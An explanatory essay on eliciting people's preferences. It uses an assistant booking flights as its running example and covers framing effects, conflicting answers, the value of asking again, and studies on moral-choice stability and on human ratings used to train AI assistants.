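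Asking for amounts gives the assistant more detail. Suppose Dana would pay at most $100 extra for the direct flight, but would need to save at least $160 to take the connection. If v is what three hours are really worth to Dana, d is a push that works in opposite directions in the two questions, and s is a push that they share, then

first answer = v − d + s

second answer = v + d + s

Half the gap between the answers is d, or $30. The average is v + s, or $130, which is above the $120 price difference, so it favors the direct flight. But s can't be calculated from the answers. Perhaps the assistant mentioned Dana's meeting the next day before asking each question, and this added $20 to each answer even though either flight would arrive in plenty of time. Without that remark, the answers would have been $80 and $140. The gap would still be $60, but the average would be $110, which favors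 the connection.

The first answer can also pull the second toward it. If Dana first says $100 and the second answer moves halfway toward that number, the second answer will be $130 instead of $160, and the average will be $115. In the reverse order, Dana would say $160 and then $130, for an average of $145. The assistant would then book a different flight depending on which question it asked first. The council could ask half the residents in each order, but the assistant can use only one order with Dana.

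Starting points influence answers in practice. Stein Holden and colleagues studied 906 farmers in rural Malawi who answered lists of choices about risk and time. Going through a list row by row from the top or the bottom biased the answers by up to 0.4 standard deviations, according to a 2025 summary by the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (NMBU). *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports a 2019 finding by Štěpán Bahník and colleagues that a first number influences people's estimates less when they also consider a number at the opposite extreme before estimating.

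### What to do when the answers conflict

Suppose the assistant asks whether Dana would pay $120 more to arrive three hours sooner, and Dana says no because that's a lot of money. After they settle the seat and the luggage, the assistant asks whether Dana would travel three hours longer to save $120, and Dana says no because that would ruin the evening. The assistant now has three reasonable options.

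The assistant could tell Dana that both questions described the same pair of flights but Dana's answers favored a different one each time, then ask which flight Dana would choose, or whether they are about equally good. It shouldn't suggest that Dana made a mistake, because people may revise an answer just to look consistent. Ideally, Dana will give a reason. If Dana explains that the last train home leaves before the later flight lands, the assistant has learned a fact it hadn't asked about, and the choice is easy.

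The assistant can ask in a third way, such as asking Dana to rank five flights or state what each is worth. In one of the 22 studies in *Why Context Influences Preferences*, 400 people considered getting two macarons on one date or three a week later. Among those who chose between the options, 88 percent took the larger one when the deliveries were a year away, but only 43 percent did when the smaller one was available right away. Among those who said how much they would pay for each, 88 and 76 percent favored the larger one. The explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost, so they attend less to the immediate context. This should work only if the features of the options track market prices, as the number of macarons does. Prices can also be biased, since people who price gambles tend to give too much weight to the size of the prize.

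The third option is to act on whichever choice is easier to undo. If Dana can cancel the direct flight for free within 24 hours but can't cancel the connection, the assistant could book the direct flight and tell Dana about the deadline. But that makes the direct flight the default, and many people never change a default, so the assistant should also say that it still doesn't know which flight Dana prefers.

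### Will a third answer settle it?

Suchy and Toussaert designed a field study that compares three ways of asking about the same meals. They planned to recruit at least 200 Oxford students for a challenge to eat less meat and refined carbohydrate for five days. Half would get free lunches, ordered from one of seven menus with different combinations of vegetarian meals, starchy meals, and meat or fish. Some students might want a smaller menu to avoid temptation.

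Each student would reveal their preferences in three ways:

- ranking the seven menus, with ties allowed
- stating the smallest payment, from £0 to £35, that they would accept to give up a place in the challenge with each menu
- choosing between a larger and a smaller menu in 12 pairs, or saying that they liked both equally

The students would then do all three tasks again. One randomly chosen task would determine the menu, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. At the end, they could also say which method and round should count for them.

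The study ran in November 2024, but Suchy and Toussaert had listed no results in the trial registry when they last updated the entry in August 2025. Their plan includes figures from a 2022 pilot with 91 people, whose answers they resampled to imitate a group of 200. The ranking showed a preference for the smaller menu in 28 percent of comparisons, the binary choices in 21 percent and the money values in 17 percent. All three methods agreed in 48 percent of comparisons, exactly two agreed in 47 percent, and all three differed in 5 percent. The pilot didn't test whether answers are stable, because the researchers simulated its second round.

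These figures imply that when two of the methods gave different answers, the third matched one of them about 86 percent of the time. In the researchers' simulation of people who answer at random, the third method would still match one of the other two about 69 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, it always would. So if Dana's third answer favors the direct flight, that majority doesn't necessarily show that Dana prefers it.

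For this reason, the assistant should let Dana say that the flights are equally good or that it's too hard to decide. If the flights are equally good, the assistant can pick either, but if Dana can't decide, more information might help. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an experiment that let people select several options at once to help distinguish indifference from indecision.

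### When is another question worth asking?

The assistant should ask again only if

chance that the answer changes the decision × average loss avoided when it does > cost of the question

Suppose after the two conflicting answers, the assistant estimates a 60 percent chance that Dana would be happier on the direct flight. Booking the wrong flight would leave Dana $40 worse off on average, in money or the value of wasted time. Dana's answer to the next question would indicate the right flight 85 percent of the time, whichever flight that is.

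Without asking, the assistant would book the direct flight. The next answer will favor the connection with probability

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.43

so there is a 43 percent chance that it changes the decision. The change will be right in 34 of those 43 cases and wrong in the other 9. The average loss avoided is therefore $40 × (34 − 9)/43, or about $23. Multiplying by 0.43 gives $10, so the question is worth asking if it costs Dana less than $10 in time and annoyance.

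As a shortcut, the question is worth (r − p)L when r is greater than p, and nothing otherwise, where p is the assistant's confidence in its current choice, r is the accuracy of the question, and L is the loss from a wrong choice. The table assumes that a question costs Dana $2.

| Situation | Confidence | Accuracy | Loss if wrong | Value | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting answers | 60% | 85% | $40 | $10 | Yes |
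| Dana has nearly always flown direct | 90% | 85% | $40 | $0 | No |
| The new question has much the same push as an earlier one | 60% | 65% | $40 | $2 | No |
| Dana doesn't care much either way | 60% | 85% | $6 | $1.50 | No |

In the second row, the assistant is still unsure, but one contrary answer would lower its confidence only to 61 percent, and it would book the direct flight anyway. The situation in the fourth row may be common. People are most likely to give conflicting answers when they like the options almost equally, which is also when a wrong choice matters least to them.

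Asking is less valuable when the booking can be reversed. If Dana would notice any mistake and could fix it for $4 worth of trouble, booking the direct flight without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × $4, or $1.60. Even a perfect question can't save more than that, so asking isn't worth $2. But if Dana would overlook half of the mistakes, the average loss from a wrong booking would be $22 and the expected loss $8.80, and a good question would be worthwhile again.

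The rule's weak point is that the assistant has to estimate all of these numbers. It can also easily leave out losses to other people, who may care a great deal about the choice even when the person answering sees little difference between the options.

### Moral choices that train software

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied a case in which other people bear the loss. Developers sometimes survey people about moral choices, usually asking each question once, and train software to choose as those people would. Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

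In the larger of two studies, researchers analyzed the answers of 52 people. People picked their usual patient more than 99 percent of the time on the three repeated choices that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial ones. Those last rates imply that two of a person's answers to the same controversial choice would differ about a fifth of the time, close to the rate in ordinary surveys. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

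Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer on average over answers that went against their usual choice. A confirmation window let them go back, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of cases, so they rarely thought they had chosen by mistake. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained. Answers were less stable when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

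This creates a problem for software that has to learn from a few questions. An efficient program will ask about close calls because they reveal the most about where someone draws the line, but people's answers to them are also the least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well this way of choosing questions works depends on the software's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary.

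Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the 73 percent for models of different people. Part of the mismatch came from training each model on so few answers. When the researchers simulated a person who followed fixed rules perfectly, predictions from different sessions' models still matched only 89 percent of the time.

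A person who regards two patients as equal may reasonably choose one today and the other tomorrow. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will care who is chosen, and recommend asking the same questions on different days when the stakes are high and the choices are likely to be hard. Those conditions fit a kidney program far better than a flight booking.

### Ratings, rankings and the training of assistants

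Developers also train assistants on people's judgments of the assistants' answers. They can ask people to rate each answer separately or to pick the better of two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment independently for 500 pairs of answers and found that the ratings and choices disagreed in 59 percent of cases.

That figure overstates the conflict. In 45 percent of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising because people rating answers on a seven-point scale often give two of them the same number. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14 percent. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed when they all used the same method, giving half credit if only one side called the pair equal. One person's agreement with the majority of three others was 63 percent. Scoring the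 ratings against the rankings in the same way also gives 63 percent, so changing the method may have caused little more disagreement than changing the person.

The method still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on rankings, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When human judges chose between those answers and a rival model's, the system trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When judges rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Those models are long obsolete, but developers still have to choose how to ask. (*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of language models, likewise finds that the match between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends heavily on how researchers elicit them.)

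*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at how 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that were worded differently but had the same meaning, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

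Those ratings include no repeats under the same framing for comparison, and some of the difference was probably noise. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. More consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the researchers argue that the inconsistency is not just random error. But a simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency could therefore select strict raters instead of careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better assistant.

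### Does repeated asking shape the person?

One objection is that an assistant that keeps asking may create the preference it is trying to find. Dana may never have thought of an evening as having a price. After three questions about hours and dollars, Dana may start to choose flights by weighing one against the other, and the assistant will record this as Dana's preference. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry when they describe human values as a moving target "partially formed by the asking."

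The usual reply is that a single question also influences people, but leaves no sign of it. If the assistant had asked only whether Dana would pay $120 more, it would have heard "no" and might have noted that Dana prefers cheap flights. It could then have booked connecting flights for years. Because it also asked the second question, it knows that Dana was torn at about $120.

This is a good reason to ask a second question, but not a tenth. Showing that a question's wording pushed Dana toward an answer doesn't undo its influence, and Dana can't correct for a conflict that only the assistant has noticed. Each further question may also lead Dana to adopt the assistant's way of looking at the choice. Asking is most justified when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. For small choices, it is usually better for the assistant to act, tell the person what was uncertain, and make the result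 easy to change.

The assistant can also limit how long one question influences it. It can store the question's wording with the answer, so that "wouldn't pay $120 more for a direct flight" doesn't turn into "prefers cheap flights". It can rely less on old answers and give more weight to what Dana does later. If Dana cancels two connecting flights in a row, that is better evidence than another answer about hours and dollars, as long as canceling was easy and Dana knew about the alternative.
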